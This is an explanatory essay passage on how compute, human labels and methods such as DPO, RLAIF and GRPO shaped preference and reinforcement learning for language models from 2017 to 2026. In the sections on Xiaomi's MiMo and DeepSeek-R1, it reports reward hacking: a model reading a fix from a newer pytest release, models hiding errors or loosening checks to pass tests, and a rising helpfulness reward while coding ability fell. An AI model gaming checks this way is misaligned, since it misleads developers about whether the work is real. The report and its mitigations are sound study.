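r(x, y) = β × log(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β × log Z(x)

Nobody can calculate Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. The reward model's loss then becomes a loss for the policy itself. For a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B, it is

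loss = −log σ(β × log(π(A | x) / π₀(A | x)) − β × log(π(B | x) / π₀(B | x)))

When training starts, π equals π₀, both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training makes A ten times as likely as before and B a tenth as likely. With β = 0.1, the policy then gives A a 61% chance of being the preferred answer, and the loss falls to 0.49. Training gives the most weight to pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model could break down.

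DPO needs no value model, no separate reward model and no generation during training. With 70-billion-parameter models, it needs 1,260 gigabytes of memory, or 16 GPUs, compared with 2,520 gigabytes for PPO with four models of that size. By the counting rules, it also needs less than half as much arithmetic per token. Training time falls even more, because the program processes existing answers in parallel, as in pre-training.

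In tests on sentiment, summarization and dialogue, DPO matched or beat PPO. But the largest model tested had 6 billion parameters, so the tests couldn't show whether the result would hold for a model like Llama 3.

### Llama 3's six rounds

Meta switched to DPO gradually. According to Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3*, Meta trained the first Llama 3 chat models, released in April 2024, with both PPO and DPO. Meta used DPO alone for the 405-billion-parameter model released in July.

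*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the series, gives two reasons for choosing DPO over PPO. In Meta's tests, DPO required less compute for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. The Llama team also regarded reinforcement learning algorithms as less stable and harder to scale. It published no figures for the compute or the difference in quality. A team member quoted in Interconnects' *frontier model post training* said that the simpler procedure had worked best and made results easier to reproduce.

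In each of six rounds, annotators compared answers from the latest models and sometimes edited the preferred answer. The team trained a reward model on all the comparisons so far and used it to choose the best of 10 to 30 answers to each prompt. It fine-tuned the model on the chosen answers and other data, then applied DPO, mostly with the newest comparisons.

Meta still trained a reward model and generated a great deal of text, but it avoided doing both in one tightly connected training run. It could generate answers at any time and on any machines, check them, and then train on them.

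The Llama team didn't disclose the number of comparisons. If it had used a million pairs of average length, one pass of DPO would have taken about 80 petaflop/s-days, less than 0.02% of the model's pre-training compute. PPO would have taken several times as much, still a small fraction of pre-training compute. Compute was therefore a reason to prefer DPO, but it didn't rule out PPO. The saving mattered more because Meta repeated the process six times and tried many variations.

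### What DPO gives up

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits DPO with more stable training than RLHF, but Meta had to modify it. DPO's loss depends only on the gap in likelihood between the preferred and rejected answers, so it can fall while both become less likely, as long as the rejected one drops faster. To prevent this, the Llama team added a next-token loss on the preferred answers. The team also excluded formatting tokens, such as the one that ends a message, from the DPO loss. Both answers contain these tokens, so the loss had pushed their probabilities up and down at the same time, and the model sometimes repeated itself or stopped abruptly.

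DPO also learns only from answers that somebody has already compared. If the policy develops a new fault during training, there is no reward model to score it poorly. Collecting all the comparisons in advance had caused a similar failure on Pong in 2017. Meta's repeated rounds partly made up for this but required more labelling. They couldn't remove the risk of reward over-optimization, which also affects DPO.

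Lambert thinks that DPO is easier to scale but that methods like PPO, which learn from new answers the model generates during training, can reach a higher level of performance. Meta, however, found that DPO performed better than the version of PPO it tried. Neither view is conclusive, since Lambert was giving a general judgement and Meta published no details of its comparison.

### The price of human labels

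By 2023, collecting human feedback could cost more than the computing for pre-training. Lambert first estimated that Llama 2's comparisons cost $20 million, then corrected this to about $8 million, or $5.60 per comparison, because he had overlooked that one conversation contains several comparisons. At $2 per GPU-hour, a plausible rental price at the time, pre-training the 70-billion-parameter model would have cost $3.4 million, and pre-training all four sizes would have cost $6.6 million.

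This is an outsider's estimate, and Lambert put the cost of the whole project at $20 million to $45 million. But it suggests that labels were a larger obstacle than compute for anyone who wanted to copy Llama 2-Chat, especially since Meta released the base models but not the comparisons.

According to Hugging Face, Meta reported more than 10 million human-annotated examples for Llama 3. At $5.60 each, they would have cost more than $56 million, but not all of them were comparisons, and Meta may have paid less.

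### Comparisons by AI

A language model can also make the comparisons. Anthropic introduced this idea in 2022 in its Constitutional AI method, which combined human and AI judgements. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tested whether AI judgements could replace human ones altogether.

Researchers gave Google's PaLM 2 a text and two possible answers, and asked it to explain which was better and then to choose "1" or "2". They used the probabilities it assigned to these two tokens as the label. Models tend to favour an answer because of its position, so they ran each comparison twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time, and averaged the results.

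They estimated that such a label would cost $0.06 at GPT-4's prices, compared with $0.67 for a human label. The $0.67 is far below Lambert's $5.60, partly because it covers only reading a short text and two summaries, while Meta's annotators wrote prompts and held whole conversations. At $0.06 each, 1.4 million comparisons would cost about $85,000, though longer texts would raise the price.

The table compares policies trained with each kind of label. The first two rows show how often people preferred each policy to the supervised model it started from, and the third shows how often they judged its replies harmless.

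| Task | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue | 76% | 88% |

In direct comparisons on the first two tasks, people had no significant preference for either policy, even though the reward models trained on AI labels were worse at predicting human choices. On helpful dialogue, their accuracy was 67.8%, against 76.0% for those trained on human labels. For summarization, combining both kinds of label brought no improvement over human labels alone.

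The PaLM 2 models that made the comparisons were pre-trained and instruction-tuned but had no reinforcement learning. Even the smallest, which was the same size as the policy, produced useful labels. People preferred summaries from the policy trained on its labels to the supervised model's summaries 68% of the time. Pre-training had thus supplied much of the judgement that developers otherwise paid people to provide.

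These experiments covered fairly simple tasks and a small policy model. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes human labels as noisy but low in bias. An AI judge is more consistent, but it can make the same mistake in every label, and more labels won't correct that. Some developers therefore send difficult cases to people and the rest to a model. Lambert recommends that newcomers start with AI feedback, and expects larger projects to add human labels later.

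Meta divided the work in a similar way for Llama 3. People supplied the preferences, while models wrote most of the answers used for supervised fine-tuning and helped to filter them. The reward model and a Llama model often disagreed when rating the same answers, which showed how unreliable a single judge can be. Training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own programming answers didn't help, and sometimes made it worse, until the team ran the code and kept only solutions that passed their tests.

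## 2024 to 2026: reinforcement learning takes a larger share of compute

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used 2.66 million GPU-hours to pre-train its V3 model in 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together then took 5,000 GPU-hours, or 0.2% as much. A month after V3, the company released R1-Zero, which it had made from the same base model with 101,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, or 3.8% as much as pre-training. By the end of 2025, DeepSeek was using more than 10% as much compute for post-training as for pre-training. Most of this growth came from reinforcement learning in which a program, rather than human preferences, determines the reward.

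### Rewards that a program can check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic test checks the model's output, and the result is the reward. Meta had earlier used such tests to choose training data, running code that Llama 3 wrote and keeping only the solutions that passed.

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe training R1-Zero with two equally weighted rewards. The first was for correct answers. On maths problems, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a program could compare it with the known answer. On competition programming problems, a program ran the model's code on test cases. The second reward was for keeping the reasoning separate from the final answer, and neither reward was based on an assessment of the reasoning itself.

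DeepSeek also replaced PPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs no value model. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and compares them with one another. For answer i with reward r, the advantage is

advantage = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so every token in a correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and every token in a wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 answers are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method needs no value model, which took up 44% of the memory in the earlier example of PPO with four 70-billion-parameter models. With an automatic check, it needs no reward model either.

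### What R1-Zero's 101,000 GPU-hours paid for

The R1-Zero run had 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, for a total of 5.3 million answers, 21 times as many as in InstructGPT's run. Each answer could be up to 32,768 tokens long, or twice that towards the end. DeepSeek used 512 of Nvidia's H800 GPUs for 198 hours, which would have cost $202,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. The model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew steadily longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent.

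*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) rounds the R1-Zero run to 100,000 GPU-hours and puts it at 3.75% of pre-training compute, measured in machine time. Its share of arithmetic operations was probably much smaller, because generating text leaves GPUs partly idle. If R1-Zero's answers averaged 8,000 tokens, which is only a guess, the counting rules put that share at about 0.5%. GPU-hours are the better measure of what reinforcement learning displaces, because laboratories pay for machine time.

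R1-Zero was good at maths but awkward to use. It mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and it scored only 46.6% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. For R1, the version meant for users, DeepSeek also fine-tuned the model on example answers and added rewards from two reward models. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by DeepSeek-V3, and the safety model on 106,000 prompts with answers marked safe or unsafe.

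DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final stage, because longer training with them could lead to reward hacking (over-optimization). In one experiment, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's score on programming problems fell. At R1-Zero's average of about 10 GPU-hours per step, 400 steps would have taken around 4,000 GPU-hours, less than 3% of the 147,000 that DeepSeek counted for R1-Zero and R1 together.

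Preference training was a small part of R1's training, but it still had a large effect on answers to general requests. The final stage raised R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, where another model compares such answers, from 62.1 to 87.6. AIME accuracy rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%, because earlier stages had already trained the model heavily on reasoning. Preference training didn't need much compute, and DeepSeek couldn't safely give it more.

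### Why an automatic check can absorb more compute

Gao and colleagues found that training against a reward model improves the policy only up to a peak, after which it gets worse. Moving the peak requires new labels or a larger reward model. A perfect check of answers to maths problems has no such peak, because a correct answer stays correct however much the policy changes. Guo and colleagues said they avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because of this limit and the compute needed to retrain them.

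One known answer can also be used to mark millions of attempts, whereas a new human comparison covers only two. Khatri and colleagues trained on a set of about 53,000 maths problems several times over, and every new attempt was still marked accurately. Hard problems also take more compute, because models solve more of them when they reason at length.

The KL penalty also matters less when answers can be checked reliably. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that a weak penalty or none could give better results in some domains, such as maths.

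However, real checks have gaps. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a paper by the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi on two models trained mainly on programming tasks, gives examples. A model asked to fix a bug in pytest, a software testing tool, installed a newer release and read the fix there. Its patch would have passed the tests. Xiaomi deleted leftover solutions, blocked network access and had another AI agent search for remaining shortcuts until it found none. Confirmed cheating then stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the final run.

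### From 3.8% to more than 10%

The V3.2 paper argues that open models had fallen behind the best closed ones partly because their developers used too little compute for post-training. For V3.2, DeepSeek used more than 10% as much compute for post-training as for pre-training. DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model with large-scale reinforcement learning in each of six domains, including maths, programming and web search, and used the specialists' outputs to train the final model. The final model then went through thousands more steps of reinforcement learning. To train it to act as an agent, using software tools over many steps, the team generated more than 1,800 practice environments and 85,000 prompts. V3.2 performed about as well as GPT-5 on reasoning benchmarks.

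Other companies have mostly disclosed ratios between their own models. According to Khatri and colleagues, who cite the companies, reinforcement learning compute grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, and by a similar factor between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. Neither ratio gives reinforcement learning's share of total compute, because the starting amounts are unknown. When Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's spending in 2024, it assumed that reinforcement learning for the o-series used anywhere from 1% to 30% as much compute as the base model.

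Xiaomi published a bill. It spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for MiMo-V2.6-Pro and $0.9 million for the smaller Flash. It didn't give the cost of pre-training alongside these figures, but DeepSeek's rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens for V3 allows an estimate. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and MiMo-V2.6-Pro uses 42 billion, so scaling the rate by active parameters gives:

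| | Flash | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 15 billion | 42 billion |
| Pre-training tokens | 48 trillion | 30 trillion |
| Pre-training cost at $2 per GPU-hour (est.) | $7 million | $12 million |
| Reinforcement learning | $0.9 million | $2.6 million |
| Reinforcement learning as a share of pre-training cost (est.) | 13% | 21% |
| DeepSWE score before and after reinforcement learning | 48.7 → 65.7 | 58.4 → 72.6 |

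DeepSWE is a test of long programming tasks. The estimate leaves out an intermediate stage of training on agent data, and Xiaomi's prices and efficiency may differ from DeepSeek's, so the shares could easily be off by a third or more.

The Pro run used a lot of compute for the amount of text involved. Each step used 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens, so the 30 steps Xiaomi charts come to about 100 billion, or 0.3% of the pre-training total. If the run ended there, reinforcement learning used about 60 to 80 times as much compute per token as pre-training. The attempts averaged well over 100,000 tokens, which the model had to generate one at a time between calls to other software.

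Xiaomi's task mix supports the view that checks drove the growth of reinforcement learning. Programming made up 68% of the mix, general tool use 12%, cybersecurity 4% and following long contexts 3%. The remaining 13% was visual design, which depends more on taste than the other categories do.

### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the return to larger runs

The new methods briefly reversed the growth in OpenAI's training runs. Epoch AI estimates that until 2024 most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for everything after it. With reasoning models, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and cost far less because the starting amount was so small. By a rough estimate that varies by benchmark, the new training let developers reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute.

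OpenAI could therefore make GPT-5 better than GPT-4.5 with less compute. It could in principle have applied the same training to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Larger models are slower to experiment on, good reinforcement learning tasks take time to build, and the company was under pressure from rivals, especially Anthropic in programming.

In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, and it seems to have been right. Its estimates for GPT-4.5 range from 40,000 H100 GPUs running for 90 days to 100,000 running for 165 days. At 40% of the chips' peak speed, that is 1.2 × 10^26 to 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP, while the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is nearly 10^27. OpenAI hasn't published how much of GPT-6 Astra's compute went to reinforcement learning, so the total doesn't show whether pre-training compute grew again or reinforcement learning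 compute rose to match it.

### How long reinforcement learning can grow faster than total compute

When reinforcement learning used a tiny share of training compute, it could grow tenfold with little effect on the total. The table shows how each further tenfold increase changes the total if pre-training compute stays the same.

| Reinforcement learning relative to pre-training | After a tenfold rise | Growth in total compute |
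|---|---|---|
| 0.19% (DeepSeek-V3, all post-training) | 1.9% | 1.02 times |
| 3.75% (R1-Zero) | 37.5% | 1.3 times |
| 37.5% | 375% | 3.5 times |
| 375% | 3,750% | 8.1 times |

A tenfold increase from R1-Zero's level would bring reinforcement learning compute to more than a third of pre-training compute. A second tenfold increase would require 3.5 times the whole previous compute budget. Reinforcement learning would then make up most of the total, so it could grow only slightly faster than the total, which has grown about fivefold a year for frontier models.

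Epoch AI cites one estimate that reinforcement learning compute was growing tenfold every four months. Starting from 3.75% of pre-training compute, it would pass pre-training within eight months, and Epoch AI concluded that such growth couldn't last much more than a year. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning compute grew more slowly. R1's two models together took 5.5% of V3's pre-training GPU-hours, and eleven months later V3.2's budget was above 10%. Developers also had to build the tasks and make sure the checks worked, so compute wasn't the only constraint.

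### A curve that levels off

Khatri and colleagues looked for an equivalent of the pre-training scaling laws in reinforcement learning, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most of their experiments trained a model of 8 billion parameters on maths problems and measured its pass rate, the share of attempts that were correct, on 1,000 problems held back from training. If R₀ is the pass rate at the start and C is the compute used so far, the pass rate followed

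R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

A is the ceiling that the curve approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Their best method had a B of about 2. At that value, a run has made 80% of its possible gain at twice C_mid, 94% at four times and 99% at ten times.

The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and its predictions for the next 50,000 closely matched the results. This is a much smaller extrapolation than OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, but it lets a developer decide halfway through a run whether to continue. It also helps developers choose between methods, because some that did better in short runs levelled off at lower performance.

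Generation and training ran on different software, which gave slightly different probabilities for the same token. Using more precise numbers in the model's last layer reduced this mismatch and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. Allowing longer answers also raised the ceiling, though progress was slower at first.

Pre-training loss had not levelled off in this way. The difference is partly that a pass rate can't exceed 1, but ceilings near 0.6 are well below that limit. The experiments held the model and the problems fixed, so they don't rule out further gains from a better base model or harder problems. *DeepSearch* (2025) found a similar flattening in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with exponentially more training bringing only marginal gains. Searching systematically through alternative lines of reasoning during training was more efficient than training for longer.

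### Dividing the compute

Two studies from 2026 asked how to spend a fixed budget. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) counted compute as the number of generated answers:

answers = problems per step × answers per problem × number of steps

In 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the best number of answers per problem rose with the compute budget, up to a limit. With 32 easier problems per step, 512 answers each worked best at the highest budgets, and going up to 2,048 didn't help. The limit was lower for harder problems.

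DeepSeek and Xiaomi both used 16 answers per problem, which looks low by comparison. But Khatri and colleagues saw almost no difference between 8 and 32 when they reduced the number of problems to keep the total number of answers the same. The two studies covered different ranges, and it isn't clear whether the larger numbers would help a frontier model.

In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) divided the compute budget among generating answers, updating the policy and computing rewards. When a simple rule computed the reward, scoring used almost no compute, and their 3-billion-parameter policy earned the highest reward when about 72% of the budget went to updates. When a 7-billion-parameter model scored each step of the reasoning, the best share for updates fell to about 44%, partly because the scoring used some of the budget. These were small experiments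 with two answers per problem, and the best division changed with the measure of success, so the percentages are not reliable for other projects.

Generation accounted for 43.8% of Xiaomi's Pro run, training for 43.5% and grading for 12.7%. Grading with a test suite alone would have cost much less, but Xiaomi also used AI graders that inspected the code, compared successful attempts at the same task and gave more credit to the better ones. Xiaomi found these graders worth the extra cost, because without them models increasingly passed tests by hiding errors or loosening checks.

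### What human preferences still do in 2026

In 2025, Guo and colleagues had no reliable reward for writing, advice and other tasks with no single right answer, so they relied on human-annotated examples for these and ran only hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek has since moved most of the judging to models. It trained V3.2 on general tasks with a generative reward model, which writes out an assessment using a separate list of criteria for each prompt.

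*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further and drops the conventional reward model that turns human comparisons into a single score. Instead, the policy judges its own answers, and reinforcement learning trains it both to judge and to answer. DeepSeek still uses human annotations but describes the set as minimal, and says the model's own reasoning lets it generalize from them to new tasks.

Xiaomi used a similar approach for visual design. A model checked each website or game against written criteria, then compared all the attempts at the same request and picked out the clearly better and worse ones. This still resembles preference training because the reward depends on which design is better, but the preferences now come from a model.

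People still contribute in other ways. Xiaomi's employees supplied real programming requests, which AI agents turned into training tasks with tests. After training, DeepSeek used people's votes on Chatbot Arena to check that a change to V3.2's architecture hadn't made the model less popular.

These reports come from Chinese companies that publish their methods in detail. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose less about their training and may well use far more human comparisons than DeepSeek does.

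### The runs still depend on the base model

A check can reward a correct answer only after the model produces one. If a model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, R1-Zero's average on AIME before training, a group of 16 attempts has a 93% chance of containing at least one success. If it solves the problem once in a thousand attempts, the chance is 1.6%, and nearly all the compute used on that problem is wasted. Xiaomi's program discarded groups in which all attempts passed or all failed.

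DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without first adding worked examples, but the pre-training data for its base model, V3-Base, already contained many. Guo and colleagues say that this data included a great deal of maths and code, and that some web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. They say this exposure enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select.

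Better base models also reduced the compute that reinforcement learning needed. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model's final result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, and its performance ceiling was much higher. On DeepSWE, MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored higher than Flash both before and after reinforcement learning. But Flash gained 17 points to Pro's 14 and ended above Pro's starting score, so starting with the stronger model did not make up for skipping reinforcement learning.

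### New abilities or existing ones?

Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Sceptics point out that a base model often finds the right answer if it gets enough attempts, so training may only make it more reliable. R1's developers partly agree, concluding that pre-trained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable check and enough compute bring it out. Khatri and colleagues, however, cite ProRL, a 2025 project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours and reported solution strategies beyond those of its base model.

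Cheng and colleagues found signs that sampling more answers per problem during training can make a model more consistent and also help it solve more hard problems. When the model could already solve a problem fairly often, the extra samples mainly improved the worst of several attempts, while on problems it had almost never solved, they improved the best of several attempts.

Part of the dispute is about how many attempts to allow. If a base model solves a problem once in 10,000 tries, a test with 100 tries will almost always record a failure. If training then raises the rate to one in two, the ability will look new on that test, even though a test with 100,000 tries would have found it in the base model. For someone using the model, the ability is effectively new. But Clay and colleagues' experiments suggest that training has to start from something the model already does occasionally. Reinforcement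 learning could still take the model well beyond that starting point, if training on easier problems makes each step of a solution common enough for the model to combine the steps on a harder problem.

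## What the cases share, where they differ, and how much compute explains

The table compares the main cases, with compute in petaflop/s-days. Most figures are estimates based on the counting rules given earlier. The last column measures the later stage in GPU-hours or money instead of operations, which gives a higher figure because generating text leaves GPUs partly idle.

| Case | Pre-training | Human comparisons | Preference or reinforcement learning stage | Share of pre-training operations | Share of GPU time or cost |
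|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari player (2017) | none | 5,500 per game | under 0.01 | – | – |
| GPT-2, 774 million, Reddit summaries (2019) | 30 | 60,000 | 0.1 | 0.4% | not disclosed |
| Summarizer, 6.7 billion (2020) | 140 | 64,832 | 0.8 | 0.6% | 6% |
| InstructGPT, 175 billion (2022) | 3,640 | 33,207 rankings | 60, of which 3 to 11 for reinforcement learning | 1.6% | 3% |
| Llama 2-Chat, 70 billion (2023) | 9,700 | 1,418,091 | 2.7 for the last PPO run | 0.03% | 0.3 to 2% |
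| Llama 3.1, 405 billion (2024) | 440,000 | not disclosed | 80 per million pairs | under 0.02% | not disclosed |
| R1-Zero (2025) | 38,000 | none | 180 | 0.5% | 3.8% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (2026) | 87,000 | not disclosed | not disclosed | – | 21% |

The estimate of 0.8 petaflop/s-days for the summarizer is much lower than the 8 calculated earlier from its GPU time. The lower estimate assumes about 550 tokens for each post and summary, and four networks of 6.7 billion parameters each. Measured this way, reinforcement learning compute grew 4- to 14-fold between the summarizer and InstructGPT, while pre-training compute grew 26-fold.

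Every language model in the table and its reward model started from a pre-trained network. Two of the four conditions for large-scale RLHF depend on pre-training: a policy that sometimes writes good answers, and a reward model that can recognize them. The other two, enough labels and enough compute for the later stage, already held for the Atari player. Pre-training also changed the most, growing about 320-fold from GPT-2 to Llama 2-Chat, while comparisons and reinforcement learning compute each grew a little over 20-fold.

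The cases differ most in where the reward comes from. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, trained mainly on tasks with automatic checks, has by far the highest share in the last column. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used over 200 times as many operations as the summarizer's, but its share is lower only because its base model took about 270 times as much compute to pre-train.

Almost everything in the table grew over time, so the table can't show which change mattered most.

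### Could anyone have paid for it sooner?

OpenAI used 60 petaflop/s-days to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, about as much as an outside estimate of 58 for all of GPT-2's pre-training. A fine-tuning run of that size would have doubled the compute used for OpenAI's largest language model in early 2019, but by 2022 it added only 1.6%. This is good evidence that rising compute made RLHF more practical, but about 51 of the 60 petaflop/s-days went to repeated pre-training text. The reinforcement learning alone would have added 5 to 19% to GPT-2's compute.

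Some companies had far more compute than this before GPT-2 existed. *AI and compute* (2018), an OpenAI analysis by Amodei and Hernandez, estimates that the production version of Google's translation system took 79 petaflop/s-days. An automated search for good network designs took 22 to 31. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, took about 300,000 times as much as AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. AlexNet took a little under 0.006, so AlphaGo Zero took around 1,700, almost half of GPT-3's total. These estimates are meant to be accurate only to within a factor of two or three.

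By late 2017, one laboratory had used nearly half as much compute on Go as GPT-3 would later need. Go suited heavy use of compute because a program can play any number of practice games and the rules determine who won. There was no comparable reason to use that much compute on text until GPT-2 and the scaling laws.

### The 1.3-billion-parameter objection

The smallest InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters, fewer than the largest GPT-2 of 2019, and labellers still preferred its outputs to those of the full GPT-3. If a model that small was useful, there may have been enough compute for RLHF years earlier.

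Part of the reply is that the small policy needed a larger reward model. OpenAI pre-trained every size of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, so the costs were:

| Part | Calculation | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the policy | 6 × 1.3 billion × 300 billion | 27 |
| Pre-training the reward model | 6 × 6 billion × 300 billion | 125 |
| Preference training, including pre-training text | 256,000 episodes | under 1 |
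| Total | | about 153 |

The total is more than two and a half times the estimate for GPT-2. Most of it went to the reward model, and almost none to preference training itself.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because a laboratory could have started the reward model from the same 1.3-billion-parameter base and used only the 27. At the rate that Stiennon and colleagues measured for summaries, a reward model that much smaller would be about 4 percentage points less accurate. The tuned model would have been worse than InstructGPT but probably still better than an untuned one. A large company could have supplied even the full 153 by October 2019, when Google released T5, which had taken about 380.

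The small InstructGPT also benefited from GPT-3 in ways this sum leaves out. According to Ouyang and colleagues, most of the answers that labellers compared came from models already fine-tuned on written answers. The training prompts came largely from OpenAI's customers, and a laboratory with only a 1.3-billion-parameter model would have had to invent most of them. Its product would also have been limited, since even a GPT-3 model ten times that size was unreliable at two-digit addition.

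So the objection is partly right. Most laboratories lacked the compute to train a modest InstructGPT until about 2019, but that can't explain the wait until 2022. OpenAI had GPT-3 by May 2020 and released InstructGPT 20 months later.

### Labels, prompts, software and customers

Better labelling is the best explanation for the progress between OpenAI's 2019 and 2020 summarizers. A laboratory could have paid and trained labellers properly in 2017, since this required no new technology, but it would have had no suitable pre-trained model to train on their judgements.

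The evidence that real users' prompts mattered is InstructGPT's lead over the models fine-tuned on the FLAN and T0 datasets. Pre-training compute can't explain that lead, because all of the models started from GPT-3. The prompts also help explain why InstructGPT came after GPT-3's release, since OpenAI needed a product before it could collect them.

New algorithms explain less, since the main parts of RLHF all existed by 2017. The transformer was the most important algorithmic advance, and it mostly benefited pre-training. Better software for generation arrived mostly after ChatGPT and made RLHF much cheaper for companies already doing it. DPO let groups that couldn't run PPO do preference training.

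Commercial demand had little to do with the 2019 and 2020 studies, which were research projects with no product. It better explains how fast RLHF spread after ChatGPT, and budgets like the estimated $8 million for Llama 2's comparisons. Demand also funded larger base models, so part of its effect came through compute. *AI and compute* anticipated this in 2018, pointing out that most neural-network computing went to running models, not training them, so companies could switch existing chips to training if the economic incentive was strong enough.

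### Which compute was scarce, and when

Compute for base models was the scarcer kind until 2023. Before GPT-2 the chips existed, but few people had a reason to use thousands of them on text. From 2020 the reason was clear, but a university could not pay $12 million for a run like GPT-3's. Once Meta released Llama 2's base models, outsiders could download the product of 9,700 petaflop/s-days of pre-training for free. They still lacked the preference comparisons, and they often lacked enough GPU memory.

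Compute for the preference stage was rarely scarce in the same way. OpenAI had enough compute for a full run on its largest model, though only enough to test two learning rates. Since 2024, reinforcement learning with automatic checks has used enough GPU time to compete with pre-training for the same machines, but as far as published figures show, human preference training still has not.

### Measuring RLHF in units of compute

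Forecasts based on compute need some way to count improvements that use hardly any. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed the compute-equivalent gain. Take a model pre-trained with compute C, apply the technique and measure its performance. Then find the compute C′ that a model of the same family would need to perform equally well without the technique. The gain is

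compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

If fine-tuning improves a score as much as using five times the pre-training compute would have, its gain is 5. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. The extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as pre-training.

They ran no experiments and used OpenAI's published results for InstructGPT. On TruthfulQA and two summarization benchmarks, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Both had trained on 300 billion tokens, so GPT-3, with about 135 times as many parameters, had used about 135 times as much compute, which puts the gain above 130. On many other language benchmarks they found little or no gain. For labellers' preferences, they estimated a gain of more than 3,900 by multiplying a gain of over 30 from supervised fine-tuning by one of over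 130 from RLHF.

The 3,900 figure deserves little weight. Davidson and colleagues call it overly optimistic because reinforcement learning had trained the model to win this kind of comparison. Multiplying the two gains assumes that they don't overlap, but the team suspects elsewhere in the paper that combining techniques brings diminishing returns. A footnote to the calculation also multiplies 4 by 130 to get 520, which doesn't match the main text and may be left over from an earlier version.

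Even the lower bound of 130 may be too high, because the method assumes that the untuned models made the best use of their compute. A model with a better balance of size and training data could have matched GPT-3's loss with about a third of the compute. If benchmark scores follow the loss, the lower bound falls to about 45.

A large gain can also mean that extra pre-training does little for the task. GPT-3 is trained to predict the next token, which doesn't particularly favour answering a request over extending it, whatever the model's size. C′ for answering requests could therefore be enormous or might not exist. The gain would then reflect the limits of next-token prediction more than how much the model learned from labellers. Gains can also vary with model size, so Davidson and colleagues avoid applying their estimates to larger models.

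They put InstructGPT's extra training at 0.31% of pre-training compute, compared with OpenAI's figure of 1.6%. Their estimate is low because they left out the repeated pre-training text.

WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained in 2021 to answer questions with a web browser, has similar difficulties. OpenAI used about 6,200 demonstrations and 21,500 human comparisons. On TruthfulQA, adding the browser and best-of-n sampling to a 760-million-parameter model helped more than moving to a GPT-3 with 220 times the compute. But this comparison does not separate the gains from looking things up and from human preferences, and larger base models improve little on TruthfulQA.

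These gains weaken one version of the compute explanation. If preference training helped as much as even a tenfold increase in pre-training on tasks that customers cared about, and used under 2% as much compute, then the compute it needed was no reason to delay it. But the gain depends on the base model, because preference training doesn't give a 1.3-billion-parameter model GPT-3's knowledge.

### Forecasts from compute trends

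*AI and compute* reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It measured the compute used to train a single model, on the grounds that this was most likely to track how powerful the best models were. Preference training would barely have changed that measure, since the 2019 run on Reddit summaries added 0.4% to the compute used to train its base model. *AI and compute* noted that important breakthroughs still happened with modest compute, but it didn't discuss human feedback when describing the trend, even though Amodei, who co-wrote it, had also co-written the Atari paper a year before.

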